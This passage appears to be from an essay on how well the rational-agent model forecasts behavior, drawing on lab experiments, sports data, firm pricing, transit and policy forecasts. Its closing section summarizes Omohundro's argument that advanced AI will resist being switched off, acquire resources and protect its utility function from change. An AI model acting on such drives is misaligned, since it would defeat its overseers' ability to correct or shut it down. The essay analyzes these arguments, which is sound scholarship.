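Many economists reply that they study markets and populations, where individual mistakes should cancel out. Mistakes do cancel out if they are as likely to go one way as the other. In the Zurich experiment, one lottery had a 95 percent chance of paying 20 francs and otherwise paid nothing, so it was worth 19 francs on average. Einsiedler reports that the students valued it at 15.16 francs on average. With 179 answers, random error would typically shift the average by only about 0.3 francs, so averaging did not remove the 3.84-franc gap.

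Expected utility allows people to value a lottery below its average payoff, so the students might just have been cautious. But to give 15.16 francs, a utility function of the form used above would have to raise money to the power 0.185. Someone with that function would value a 50% chance of winning 20 francs at less than half a franc. Prospect theory with the Zurich estimates predicts a value of about 14 francs for the original lottery without implying such extreme caution.

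The reply is stronger when something other than averaging corrects the mistakes. The budget limits Becker describes make total demand fall when prices rise, whatever shoppers are thinking, and a trader who profits from other people's mistakes may push a price back toward its correct level. But these mechanisms correct only some outcomes. Nobody can easily trade against a family's decision to buy too much insurance, so if most families make this mistake, total insurance sales will be too high.

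Averages can also leave out information a forecaster needs. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that a model might correctly predict that a price cut will raise sales by 5 percent but not predict which customers will buy more. The sales prediction is enough for a shop ordering stock, but not for one deciding which customers should get a coupon.

### Behavioral models as as-if models

Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer accept that people depart from the rational-agent model but deny that behavioral economists have described how people decide. In *As-If Behavioral Economics* (2010), they argue that models such as prospect theory are almost surely wrong as descriptions of mental processes. Behavioral economists criticize Friedman's followers for unrealistic assumptions, then add parameters to the standard model until it fits people's choices. Someone who followed prospect theory literally would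 have to do everything an expected-utility maximizer does and also convert each probability into a weight, for example by raising 0.05 to the power 0.525. Lottery players don't do this calculation, just as Friedman's billiard player doesn't solve equations to plan his shots.

The criticism is fair, but defenders of prospect theory can still use Friedman's argument, since the theory predicts how people value simple lotteries much better than expected utility does. However, they can no longer claim to have found the process behind the choices, and that claim would have given a forecaster a reason to trust the model in unfamiliar conditions.

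Models that do describe a process have not clearly done better so far. Peterson and colleagues tested one called BEAST, in which people combine a gamble's average payoff with several kinds of mental simulation. BEAST predicted best when there was little data to learn from, but their unrestricted network predicted better once there was more.

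## Whether experience, expertise and high stakes bring behavior closer to the model

Most people in the behavioral experiments were answering unfamiliar questions with little at stake. But Friedman's billiard player is an expert at a task he has practiced for years. If practice and high stakes bring people close to the rational-agent model, a forecaster can still use it to predict what bond traders and surgeons will do, even if it fails for students in a laboratory.

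Sports are good tests of this because economists know what the players want and can see what they do. Palacios-Huerta (2025), in *The beautiful dataset*, argues that sports combine the advantages of the laboratory and the field. But sports differ in how often a decision comes up, how quickly and clearly a player learns of a mistake, and whether opponents can exploit it.

### Penalty kicks

A soccer penalty kick takes about 0.3 seconds to reach the goal, so the goalkeeper has to choose a side before seeing where the ball is going. In equilibrium, each player chooses a side at random, in proportions that give the opponent no reason to favor either side. A kicker should therefore score equally often on both sides, and his earlier kicks should not help anyone predict his next one.

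Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, tested this with 1,417 penalties, mostly from Spain, Italy and England. Kickers have a natural side, which for a right-footed player is the goalkeeper's right. They scored at these rates:

| | Goalkeeper chooses the natural side | Goalkeeper chooses the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to the natural side | 69.9% | 92.9% |
| Kick to the other side | 95.0% | 58.3% |

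If goalkeepers choose the natural side with probability g, kickers do equally well on both sides when

69.9g + 92.9(1 − g) = 95.0g + 58.3(1 − g)

The solution is for goalkeepers to choose the kicker's natural side 58.0 percent of the time, and they actually chose it 57.7 percent of the time. By the same reasoning, kickers should choose their natural side 61.5 percent of the time, and they did so 60.0 percent of the time.

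Averages can hide opposite mistakes by different players, so Palacios-Huerta also individually tested 42 players who had each faced or taken at least 30 penalties. Success rates on the two sides differed significantly for three of them, and about two would by chance alone. He also found no pattern in the order of their choices. But 30 or 40 kicks are too few to reveal a moderate mistake. One kicker scored 74 percent of the time on one side and 90 percent on the other, and the test could not rule out that he was equally good on both.

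In 2002, Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose studied 459 penalties from the French and Italian leagues. Most of the kickers took only a few, so the researchers tested predictions that should hold across players, such as that kickers choose the center more often than goalkeepers do. They found that the data matched these predictions.

Most players in Palacios-Huerta's data faced no more than 15 to 20 penalties in a season, but each one had a clear result within a second. Opponents also exploit habits. Goalkeepers keep written records, and almost every penalty is on television, so they soon learn to dive toward a kicker's favorite corner.

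Players may not need to be professionals to behave as the theory of mixed strategies predicts. In *Testing mixed strategies in the field*, Sentana (2025) had junior players take penalties repeatedly against the same opponents. The results were consistent with the theory, although the least experienced goalkeepers behaved differently.

### Tennis serves

A tennis server also has to be unpredictable. Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, illustrate this with a server who, when serving left, wins 58 percent of points if the receiver expects left and 79 percent if the receiver expects right. When serving right, the server wins 73 percent if the receiver expects left and 49 percent if the receiver expects right. If the receiver expects left two-thirds of the time, the server wins 65 percent in either direction. If the receiver expects left only half the time, the server can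 win 68.5 percent by always serving left.

Walker and Wooders watched videotapes of ten major tennis matches. Each match gave them four tests, one for each server on each side of the court. The server's success differed significantly between serves to the left and serves to the right in only one of the 40 tests. When Walker and Wooders applied the same test to laboratory experiments, the participants failed it.

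*Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) repeated the test with 465,262 serves recorded by a ball-tracking system in more than 3,000 matches. Men serving from the right-hand side of the court won 65.0 percent of points after a first serve to the left and 64.7 percent after one to the right. In tests of individual players within matches, 5.06 percent showed a significant difference, almost exactly the 5 percent that chance would produce. The large sample makes this much stronger evidence than the penalty kicks.

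Women fitted the theory slightly less well, with a corresponding gap of 57.9 to 56.6 percent. The receiver's guesses determine whether the server does equally well in both directions, so Gauriot and colleagues divided the women's matches by the receiver's rank. Highly ranked receivers passed the test, but lower-ranked ones clearly failed. The researchers suspect that even lower-ranked men passed because of selection. Men's first serves average 160 kilometers an hour, compared with 135 for women's, so a man who guesses badly loses more points and may never reach a major tournament.

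The same players did not behave as the other half of the theory predicts, because they changed direction too often. For players who serve left and right equally often overall, the estimates imply that after a serve to the right, a man will serve right again only 42 percent of the time and a woman only 34 percent. Higher-ranked men were less predictable, but among women, rank made no difference. A forecaster can therefore use the model to predict how often a man will win points serving in each direction, but should expect his next serve to change direction.

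In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) looked for mistakes that these averages might hide. They included serves aimed at the receiver's body, and let the chance of success depend on the score and the direction of the two previous first serves. A player who has just served left may serve left again more accurately, or the receiver may return it better, so some repetition or switching could be rational. Even after allowing for this, they rejected equilibrium play in all 99 combinations of server, receiver and playing surface they studied.

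They then calculated where each player should have served. By their estimate, Rafael Nadal won 71 percent of his service games against Novak Djokovic and could have won 91.5 percent. Small gains on each point add up over a game, so a server who raises his share of points from 50 to 55 percent raises his share of games from 50 to 62 percent. Even so, if Nadal had the same chance of winning every point, reaching 91.5 percent would require raising his share of points from about 59 to 71 percent, which is a lot to gain from aiming differently.

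Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that Djokovic would soon adapt. To allow for errors in their estimates, they also tried the new strategies against hundreds of simulated variations of each opponent. But they centered the variations on the same estimates they had used to choose the strategies, so a lucky run in the data could still make one direction look too good. They have better evidence that elite players make mistakes than of how much those mistakes hurt them. Testing the strategies on later matches would be more convincing.

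They trace the mistakes mainly to wrong beliefs about what works against a particular opponent. Such beliefs are hard to correct because a player may face the same combination of opponent, score and previous serves only a few times a year.

Players may find it easier to decide how hard to try on each point. Points won in a lost game count for nothing toward the match, so some points are worth more effort than others. Kawamoto and Takeshita (2026), in *Rules create unequal rewards*, concluded that elite players distribute their effort efficiently.

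### Taking the skill into the laboratory

If experts learn a general ability to play strategically, they should also do well at unfamiliar games. *Experientia Docet* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2008) reported that professional soccer players came very close to equilibrium in a laboratory game with the same structure as a penalty kick.

In 2010 Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley tried to reproduce this result with American professional soccer players, and also tested professional poker and bridge players. None of these groups played the equilibrium strategies. Wooders argued the same year that Palacios-Huerta and Volij's data did not fit equilibrium either.

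Levitt, List and Sally Sadoff later tested chess experts, who are used to reasoning several moves ahead, in the centipede game. Two players take turns choosing whether to end the game by taking the larger share of a pot or to let the pot grow. If both players care only about money, reason backward from the last move and expect each other to do the same, the first player will end the game at once. The chess experts played much as students do. They may have understood the logic but doubted that their opponents would follow it.

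Expertise therefore seems to be narrow. A goalkeeper's record against penalties is a good reason to expect him to be unpredictable on the field, but not to expect him to choose a pension wisely.

### The endowment effect and experienced traders

The best-known evidence for the endowment effect comes from a 1990 study in which Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to half of a class of 44 students at Cornell University and let them trade with the rest. Because the researchers handed out the 22 mugs at random, about half should have gone to students who valued them less than their classmates, so about 11 should have changed hands. Between one and four did in each of four rounds of trading. Sellers typically wanted about $5.25, roughly twice what buyers would pay. The same students had traded almost exactly as theory predicts when the goods were tokens with a fixed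 cash value, so they understood the market.

List ran a similar experiment at a sports card show, where some people trade for a living. He gave each participant one of two pieces of baseball memorabilia at random and offered to swap it for the other. Without an endowment effect, about half should accept, however popular each item is. In results published in 2003, about 45 percent of dealers swapped, compared with 23 percent of ordinary visitors. Among the visitors, about 47 percent of frequent traders swapped, compared with about 7 percent of the others.

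People who feel little attachment to their possessions may be more likely to become dealers, so the comparison alone doesn't show that trading changes people. List later assigned extra trading experience at random and found that it weakened the effect. Dealers also swapped mugs and chocolate bars readily, so their willingness to trade carried over to unfamiliar goods better than strategic skill did. This habit is easier to transfer because a dealer only has to think of any object as something to exchange.

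Dealers trade constantly and can measure the results in money, and those who refuse good swaps will earn less than those who accept them. But contact with markets doesn't always bring behavior closer to the model. In 2014 Coren Apicella and colleagues reported that Hadza hunter-gatherers in remote parts of Tanzania showed no endowment effect, while those with more exposure to markets and tourists did. Regular practice at trading may matter more than living near a market.

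### Golf putts

Professional golfers putt thousands of times a year for large prizes and see the result of each putt within seconds. Only the total number of strokes counts, but every hole has a par, the number of strokes a skilled player should need. A player who misses a putt for par does worse than par, while one who misses a putt for birdie (one stroke better than par) usually still makes par. Loss aversion would therefore lead players to try harder on par putts.

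In 2011 Devin Pope and Maurice Schweitzer reported a study of more than 2.5 million putts on the PGA Tour, measured by laser. Players made birdie putts about two percentage points less often than similar par putts. Par putts often follow an earlier attempt on the same green, which shows the player how the ball rolls, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. They estimated that the gap added about one stroke to a typical player's score in a 72-hole tournament.

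Each putt gives the player immediate feedback, but it doesn't show him this mistake. If a golfer makes 80 percent of par putts and 78 percent of comparable birdie putts, he would need to compare more than 3,000 putts of each kind before the gap was twice the typical random error. Opponents can't exploit the mistake, because nothing they do makes his birdie putts harder. And if most of his rivals share the habit, it doesn't put him behind them.

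The mistake is also small. A forecaster who ignored it would still predict roughly how many putts a professional will make, but would wrongly expect the same success rate on par putts as on birdie putts.

### Fourth down

*Do Firms Maximize?* (Romer 2005, published in 2006) used a decision in American football to test the claim that competition makes firms maximize. A team has four attempts to advance ten yards. If the first three fall short, it can use the fourth to kick the ball, either through the goalposts for 3 points or far down the field to the other team, which is called a punt. Or it can "go for it" and try to gain the remaining yards, but if it fails, it gives up the ball on the spot.

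Romer thought the theory ought to work here. Winning is worth a great deal to a team, coaches earned about $3 million a year, and more than a fifth of them left or lost their jobs each year. The decision comes up in every game, and everyone can see what other teams do.

He used first-quarter plays from 732 games to estimate how many points each position on the field is worth. A touchdown is worth about 6.4 points, after subtracting the value of the kickoff that the other team then receives, and a field goal is worth 2.4. Suppose a team is two yards from the goal line on fourth down. It has about a 3/7 chance of a touchdown if it goes for it. If it fails, the other team has to start next to its own goal line, which is worth roughly 1.5 points to the team that failed. Going for it is therefore worth

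3/7 × 6.4 + 4/7 × 1.5 = 3.6

This is well above the 2.4 points from a field goal. Going for it would be better even if the chance of a touchdown were only 20 percent. Teams in Romer's sample faced this situation nine times and kicked every time. He estimated that this lowered their chance of winning by about 3 percentage points. They were also far too cautious elsewhere on the field. *Strategies on fourth down from a mathematical point of view* reports that Romer's analysis favors going for it at midfield with up to five yards to gain.

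Teams so rarely went for it on fourth down that Romer had to estimate their chances of converting from third-down plays, when defenses may behave differently. He considered this and several other objections and concluded that none changed the main result.

Football was slow to respond. Michael Lewis, whose book *Moneyball* described a similar resistance in baseball, complained about it for ESPN in 2006, when Romer's paper had been online for more than four years. The large changes came much later:

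- On fourth down with one yard to gain, teams went for it less than half the time in 2017 and 69 percent of the time early in the 2020 season, as ProFootballTalk's *Fourth down conversions way up this year* (2020) reports.
- Teams averaged 30.75 fourth-down attempts each in the 2025 season, up from 16.72 ten years earlier, according to PFF's *Identifying the NFL’s most and least aggressive teams on fourth down*.
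- Late in the 2025 season, punts were at a record low of 3.54 per team per game. Fox Sports' *NFL's fourth-down revolution and new rules lead to record-low punts in 2025* attributes this partly to bolder coaches, but also to a new kickoff rule and to balls that teams can kick further.

Fox Sports reports that between 2014 and 2024, teams facing fourth down with one yard to go in the opponent's half went from trying to gain it 70 percent of the time to 88 percent, while their success rate rose from 64 to 72 percent. If coaches had been kicking because they knew the extra attempts would fail, the success rate should have fallen. Better plays may account for some of the rise, but it supports Romer's claim that teams had been too cautious.

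Competition was slow to correct the mistake partly because its effect on a team's record was small compared with luck. *What was lost?*, a study of 13 years of games, estimates that a better fourth-down strategy would have been worth about 0.4 wins a year to each team. Luck typically shifts an average team's record by about two wins in a 16-game season. A team would need about 25 seasons before the typical effect of luck on its average fell to 0.4 wins a year. Opponents also had no way to punish excessive punting except by taking the ball, and since nearly all teams punted too much, few fell behind because of it.

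Coaches may also have been protecting their jobs, because a failed gamble attracts more blame than a punt. *Decision-making on the hot seat and the short list* found that college coaches who were more likely to be fired went for it less often. Such a coach could be rational even if his choices don't maximize his team's chance of winning. We can't tell from the later change how much of the earlier caution came from ignorance and how much from fear, because the spread of statistical analysis both informed coaches and gave them an excuse when a gamble failed. Either way, someone who assumed that teams maximize wins would have mispredicted fourth downs for decades.

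### Prices and management in ordinary firms

Few businesses have records as complete as a football league's, but economists have found similar mistakes in some that do. In a 2019 paper, Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow studied prices at 73 American chains of food stores, drugstores and general retailers. Under the markup formula that Heflebower's colleagues never checked, a store should charge 2 dollars for a product that costs it 1 dollar if a 1 percent price rise cuts sales by 2 percent, but only 1.50 dollars if it cuts them by 3 percent. They found that customers' sensitivity to price varied widely among a chain's stores, yet most chains charged nearly the same price for a product at all of them. They estimated that this uniform pricing cost the median chain about 16 million dollars in profit a year.

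Average prices, however, differed between chains broadly as profit maximization predicts. A forecaster could therefore use the model to predict which chains are expensive, but it would give her wrong predictions about how a chain's prices differ between a rich suburb and a poor one.

The estimate assumes that different prices would not anger customers or damage the brand. People in the industry gave such concerns, along with managers' inertia, as reasons for uniform prices. A chain gets weekly sales figures, but if it never varies its prices between stores, those figures don't show what it would have earned by doing so. Its rivals set prices in much the same way, so they put little pressure on it to find out.

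Nicholas Bloom and four colleagues ran an experiment that changed how large textile plants near Mumbai were managed. Many of the plants kept poor records of defects and let yarn pile up in disorder. The researchers chose some plants at random to receive five months of free advice from an international consulting firm on 38 standard practices, such as recording the causes of defects and tracking stock. Other plants received only a one-month assessment. In their 2013 paper, the researchers reported that the advice raised productivity by 17 percent in the first year and estimated that it added about $300,000 to a plant's annual profit.

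This is direct evidence against the claim that surviving firms must be close to maximizing profit. It also supports what firms told Lester in the 1940s, that they could respond to higher wages by becoming more efficient. The owners had strong incentives and years of experience, but they had either not heard of the practices or doubted that the practices would be profitable. Without good records, a plant's managers could see that cloth was defective but not which machine or batch of yarn had caused the defect.

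Competition had not removed the badly run plants. The families that owned the firms were reluctant to trust outsiders with senior jobs, so a well-run firm could grow only as far as family members had time to manage it. High tariffs also kept out foreign cloth. When the researchers returned about nine years after the experiment began, the plants that had received the advice were still better managed, although they had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. Few of the practices had spread to other firms in the study.

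## Whether the model forecasts behavior under new conditions

A goalkeeper's past penalties are a fairly good guide to his next one. But governments and companies often need to forecast how people will respond to something new, such as a railway, a subsidy or a merger. As in Hausman's used-car argument, a model that does well in familiar cases may fail in an unfamiliar one. Economists have checked several such forecasts against what people and firms later did.

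### The BART forecast

In the early 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden set out to forecast how many people would ride to work on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), an electric railway then being built around San Francisco. Planners then relied on gravity models, which divide a city into zones and assume that travel between two zones rises with their size and falls with the time the trip takes. McFadden, whose team's motto was "Zones don't travel; people travel," recalled in Access Magazine that these models discard what planners know about individuals, such as whether a worker has a car.

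McFadden instead used a random-utility model. Each way of getting to work has a utility for each worker. Part of it, V, is a weighted sum of things a researcher can measure, such as cost, riding time and walking time. The rest is random and covers whatever the researcher can't see, such as a bad knee. The worker picks the option with the highest total. Under a convenient assumption about the random part, the chance that the worker picks option i is

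P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + …]

with one term in the brackets for each available option. Economists call this the multinomial logit model.

The weights come from choices people have already made. *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (Train 1977) estimated them from 771 Bay Area workers surveyed before BART opened. Each minute of walking in a round trip had a weight of −0.0689, so ten more minutes roughly halve the odds of choosing an option (exp(−0.689) ≈ 0.50). If a worker was equally likely to drive or take the bus, adding ten minutes of walking to the bus trip would cut the chance of taking the bus from 50 to 33 percent. Workers behaved as if they would give up 2.43 hours' pay to avoid an hour of walking and 0.91 hours' pay to avoid an hour of riding the bus.

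To forecast how many people will use a new railway, a researcher puts its fares, riding times and walking times into the same formula. This assumes that commuters mind a minute's walk to a station exactly as much as a minute's walk to a bus stop.

The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 percent of work trips. McFadden's team forecast 6.3 percent, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 percent. McFadden admits that his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it overestimated bus use and people's willingness to walk to public transport. The official forecast was also a weak benchmark, since by his account it combined loose gravity-model calculations with some boosterism.

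Train, who also worked with McFadden at Berkeley, used the weights from before BART to predict how a new sample of workers traveled after it opened:

| Way of getting to work | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% |
| Carpool | 21.0% | 21.6% |
| Bus, reached on foot | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| Bus, reached by car | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% |
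| BART, reached by bus | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| BART, reached by car | 3.9% | 5.2% |

In this test, BART's predicted share was 12.3 percent and its actual share was 6.8 percent. McFadden does not explain in his article why his own forecast of 6.3 percent was so much closer. Train had compared several versions of the model and had trouble getting reasonable forecasts from them, so McFadden's famous figure probably makes the method look more reliable than it was.

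The model's worst error was in predicting how many people would walk to BART. It predicted about 48 in a sample of roughly 635 workers, but only four did. One of three explanations Train considered was that the logit formula assumes a new option draws people from all the existing ones in proportion to their current shares, even if it closely resembles one of them. Suppose half of all workers drive and half take the bus, and a train opens that is just like the bus. The formula predicts that a third will use each, although the train should mostly attract bus riders. But this property was not the main problem, because the logit model overpredicted public transport use by 37 percent, and models without the property still overpredicted it by 22 and 35 percent.

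Train found better evidence for the other two explanations. Walking to BART had some drawback that the model did not include. The walking times for buses were also wrong, because the researchers had taken them from a computer simulation of the bus network planned for 1980, which had more lines and therefore shorter walks. In both cases, the researchers had described the commuters' options badly, so the errors are not evidence that commuters failed to choose what they preferred.

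### School attendance in Mexico

In 1997 the Mexican government began PROGRESA, a program that paid poor rural families if their children attended school regularly. Including some smaller benefits, the payments averaged about 55 dollars a month, roughly a quarter of a family's income. Officials randomly assigned 320 villages to receive the program and 186 to serve as controls.

Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, tried to predict the program's effect using only families that had not yet received any money. The schools charged no fees, so the data could not show how families respond to a change in the price of schooling. But a child who attends school gives up wages. In the simplest version of their model, parents send a child to school if

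value of schooling to the parents ≥ child's wage − subsidy

For example, a family offered a 2,000-peso subsidy whose child could earn 6,000 pesos should behave like an unsubsidized family whose child could earn 4,000. An economist can therefore learn about the effect of a subsidy by comparing families whose children could earn different wages.

In the full model, couples look ahead when they decide whether to have another baby and whether each child should study, work or stay at home. Todd and Wolpin predicted school attendance among subsidized children aged 12 to 15 to within one percentage point. About three-quarters of both the girls and the boys attended.

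The model was less accurate about how much of this attendance the subsidy had caused. For girls in the subsidized villages, it predicted an increase of 10.1 percentage points, and the experimental estimates ranged from 7.9 to 10.3. For boys it predicted a similar increase, but the experimental estimates were smaller and mostly not significantly different from zero. The model also tended to underestimate attendance without the subsidy by a few points, so its prediction of boys' attendance with the subsidy seems to have been close partly because the two errors offset each other. Some of the discrepancy may be due to chance or to the choice of families. Todd and Wolpin studied only families that produced no crops for sale, and in the full experiment boys responded about as much as girls.

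Economists can also use a model like this to evaluate policies that nobody has tried. Todd and Wolpin calculated that the government could increase the gain in schooling by about a quarter, at the same cost, by paying nothing for the lower grades and 43 percent more for grade 6 and above. The experiment could not test this prediction, because every subsidized village had the same payment schedule.

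### Prices after mergers

When two competitors plan to merge, regulators want to know how much prices will rise. Suppose an airline raises a fare and loses ten passengers, four of them to a rival. If the two airlines merge, the new company keeps the profit on those four, so it has more reason to raise the fare.

A merger simulation turns this reasoning into a forecast. An economist estimates how customers switch between products when prices change. She then assumes each firm sets the price that maximizes its profit, given its rivals' prices, and works backward to find marginal costs. For example, under the simple markup formula, a firm that charges $40 and would lose 4 percent of its sales if it raised its price by 1 percent must have a marginal cost of $30. Finally, she changes who owns which products to reflect the merger and recalculates all the prices. She therefore relies on profit maximization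 twice, first to infer costs she can't observe and then to predict the new prices. If the firm's true marginal cost is $35 and it sets prices by habit, the simulation starts with the wrong cost and then applies the wrong pricing rule.

In *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, Peters (2006) compared simulated prices with actual ones after five American airline mergers in the 1980s. The standard method did not generally forecast prices accurately, and an important reason was that the airlines did not compete in the way it assumed. In an earlier version covering six mergers, Peters (2003) had concluded that simulations could account for a large part of the price changes. The simulated prices were also sensitive to how he modeled passengers' choices.

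Merger simulations have both underestimated and overestimated price increases. Weinberg (2011), in *More Evidence on the Performance of Merger Simulations*, studied Procter & Gamble's purchase of the tampon maker Tambrands. Simulations predicted that the merging firms' prices would rise by about 1 percent, well below direct estimates of the actual increase. But Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations*, found that simulations of 101 mergers in packaged consumer goods typically predicted increases that were too large. The simulations still identified the mergers that led to large price changes better than simpler screening methods did. A regulator can therefore use them to decide which mergers to worry about, but should not rely on the exact figures.

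*Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI* (Chiang, Collison and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network on past data to learn how airlines set prices, then uses it to predict fares after the 2013 merger of American Airlines and US Airways. The average squared error was 66.93, compared with 365.71 for the standard method. The median predicted increase was 2.05 percent with the neural network and 1.45 percent with the standard method, while a direct estimate put the actual effect at 2.92 percent.

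### The Lucas critique

In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that a pattern in past data can break down when a government changes its policy, because people adjust to the new policy. One of his examples was the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that unemployment in percent is

6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

In a hypothetical economy, everyone expects inflation of 2 percent. Unemployment is 6 percent in years when inflation is 2 percent and 5 percent in years when it is 4 percent. If inflation stays at 4 percent permanently, unemployment returns to 6 percent once people expect the higher inflation. A forecaster who knows only the earlier figures may wrongly predict that unemployment will stay at 5 percent.

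People's goals and constraints may stay the same when a policy changes, so modeling them can help predict how behavior will respond. Todd and Wolpin describe a test of this approach by Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise. In 1982 a firm offered older workers a bonus to retire. Using data from before the offer, a model of workers who plan ahead predicted departures better than a statistical model fitted to past behavior. But when Wolpin and Michael Keane forecast young men's later occupations, their model of planned careers did better than a statistical model for white-collar jobs and worse for blue-collar ones.

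Modeling goals helps predict the response to a new policy only if the forecaster has the goals right and the policy doesn't change them. In a study published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had Israeli day-care centers start fining parents who picked up their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centers dropped the fine, whereas a model of parents who weigh money against time predicts that a fine will reduce lateness. A likely explanation is that parents had felt obliged to be punctual and came to see lateness as something they could pay for. An economist could add guilt to the parents' utility function, but to forecast the result, she would have needed to know beforehand that a fine would reduce the guilt.

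Estimated preferences are also patterns in past data, so Lucas's objection can apply to them. The BART researchers measured how much commuters disliked walking to a bus, but Train's results show that this measurement did not fully capture how commuters felt about walking to a train.

### Why individual rationality says little about a market

Even if a forecaster knows that every consumer is rational, she may not know which way total demand will move. Suppose that everyone eats rice and cooking oil in equal amounts, a liter of oil for each kilogram of rice. Each farmer owns 100 kilograms of rice, each town dweller owns 100 liters of oil, and oil costs 1 dollar a liter. If rice also costs 1 dollar, everyone can afford 50 kilograms of it with the matching oil. If rice rises to 3 dollars, a farmer's stock is worth 300 dollars, which buys 75 kilograms with the oil, while a town dweller can afford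 only 25. Total demand therefore depends on who lives in the village:

| Village | Rice demanded at $1 | Rice demanded at $3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 farmer, 3 town dwellers | 200 kg | 150 kg |
| 2 farmers, 2 town dwellers | 200 kg | 200 kg |
| 3 farmers, 1 town dweller | 200 kg | 250 kg |

These people are all rational and have the same tastes, yet total demand can fall, stay the same or rise. In the village with two farmers, supply is also 200 kilograms, so every price clears the market and the model can't predict which price will prevail. Demand among Becker's random shoppers reliably fell because each had a fixed 100 dollars. Here, the price of rice also changes people's incomes.

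In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that this problem is general. Their theorem concerns excess demand, the amount of each good that people want minus the amount they own. If all consumers are rational in the standard sense, total excess demand has no sudden jumps, does not change if every price doubles, and has a total value of zero because everyone's purchases and sales must balance. Rationality implies almost nothing else about total excess demand, because any pattern that meets these conditions could come from some group of rational consumers, as long as no price is close to zero.

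The theorem shows only what is possible and doesn't describe real markets. Werner Hildenbrand argued that demand normally falls as prices rise because of how incomes and spending vary among households. Economists can measure this variation, but they can't derive it from the assumption that people are rational.

### Kirman on the representative agent

Many economists responded to Lucas by modeling a whole country as a single household that plans ahead, called a representative agent. But a group of consistent people need not behave like one consistent person. The inconsistent shopper from earlier bought one loaf and two cartons of milk when bread cost 1 dollar and milk 2, then two loaves and one carton when the prices were reversed. A couple could buy the same two baskets even though each partner chose consistently. Ann buys only bread and has 1 dollar on the first day and 4 on the second,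 while Bob buys only milk and has 4 dollars and then 1. An economist who treats the couple as one agent would conclude that it wasted 20 percent of its money.

In 1992, Alan Kirman used a two-person example to show that a representative agent can match a group's total purchases and still misrepresent what its members want. Both people prefer one situation to another, but the representative agent has the opposite preference. A government that used this agent to choose between two policies could pick the one that everybody likes less. Kirman also argued that the agent may respond to a new policy differently from the people it represents, so matching their past behavior does not guarantee good forecasts.

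McFadden and Todd and Wolpin avoided this problem by predicting the choices of varied individuals or families and adding them up.

### What made the successful forecasts work

The BART forecasts relied mainly on measured preferences (how commuters had traded time against money) and known constraints (what each route would cost them). The assumption that commuters maximize utility was less important, because the random part of the formula can represent mistakes as easily as hidden tastes. McFadden thinks such forecasts are often roughly right because people learn rules that keep them from straying too far from their interests.

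The rationality assumption mattered more in Mexico. Todd and Wolpin could predict the effect of a subsidy from differences in wages only by assuming that parents treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of lost wages. Parents can be consistent in this way without doing the calculations in the full model. There is also some evidence that assuming foresight helps, since Keane and Wolpin got implausible forecasts from a version of their career model in which young men ignored the future.

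In the merger studies, the assumption about how firms set prices was a major source of error, so a forecaster needs to know how firms compete as well as what they want. The errors don't show that firms fail to maximize profit, because firms that collude may be maximizing it too. Chiang and colleagues used data on many routes and years to learn how firms compete, but they warn that theory may be a better guide when a merger would create a market unlike any in the past. The forecaster then has to assume how the firms will compete, and Peters found that the standard assumption was often wrong for airlines.

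## The argument that advanced AI will maximize expected utility

Economists forecast train travel and school attendance using measured preferences and known constraints, but we have neither for a far more capable AI. Some AI researchers nevertheless argue that advanced AI will come to maximize expected utility however its builders designed it, and that we can use this to predict a good deal of its behavior even if nobody knows its goals.

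### Omohundro's self-improving machines

In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) granted that *homo economicus* is a poor model of people but argued that it will describe AI much better. He argued that a system that understands its own design and can change it will look for what he called vulnerabilities, which use up its resources without any benefit by its own standards. Circular preferences, for example, can lead an agent to waste fuel driving from city to city and back to where it started.

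Omohundro once watched a bird with a similar fault. It mistook its reflection in his car's bumper for a rival, flew at it for hours, and came back every day for a month. If birds had evolved among shiny bumpers, those that ignored their reflections would have left more offspring. But evolution corrects mistakes only in situations a species has faced, while a self-improving AI can search for mistakes it hasn't made yet and fix them.

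Omohundro concluded that an agent with no vulnerabilities must maximize expected utility, and presented this as a theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had started from axioms, but Omohundro thought it was hard to argue that an AI with a complicated history would obey them. He thought it was easier to argue that the AI would avoid losses from its mistakes. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) describes the result as convergence on a design that comes from von Neumann's work on economics.

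Rational agents can have very different goals, but in *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) pointed out that more space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal. He therefore expected most advanced AI systems to use resources efficiently, protect themselves, acquire more resources and invent new ways of reaching their goals. By his reasoning, a chess program would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off, and it might even want to build a spaceship, since most resources are in space. He also expected self-improving systems to write down their goals as utility functions, and almost all of them to protect these functions from change. He called these tendencies "drives" and thought that designers could counteract them.

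Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a related argument from coherence. He argued that an agent whose behavior fits no consistent set of probabilities and utilities must be giving up something it wants. He expects a highly capable AI not to do this.

There are three routes by which AI might come to fit the rational-agent model, and economists have used a version of each:

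- **Avoiding sure losses.** An AI that notices it is wasting resources may repair its preferences. This turns the money-pump argument from advice into a prediction.
- **Selection.** Developers keep the systems that do best in training, and users abandon agents that waste their money. Alchian and Friedman argued similarly about firms.
- **Usefulness in prediction.** The model may predict an AI's behavior even if the AI never calculates an expected utility. This is Friedman's as-if method.

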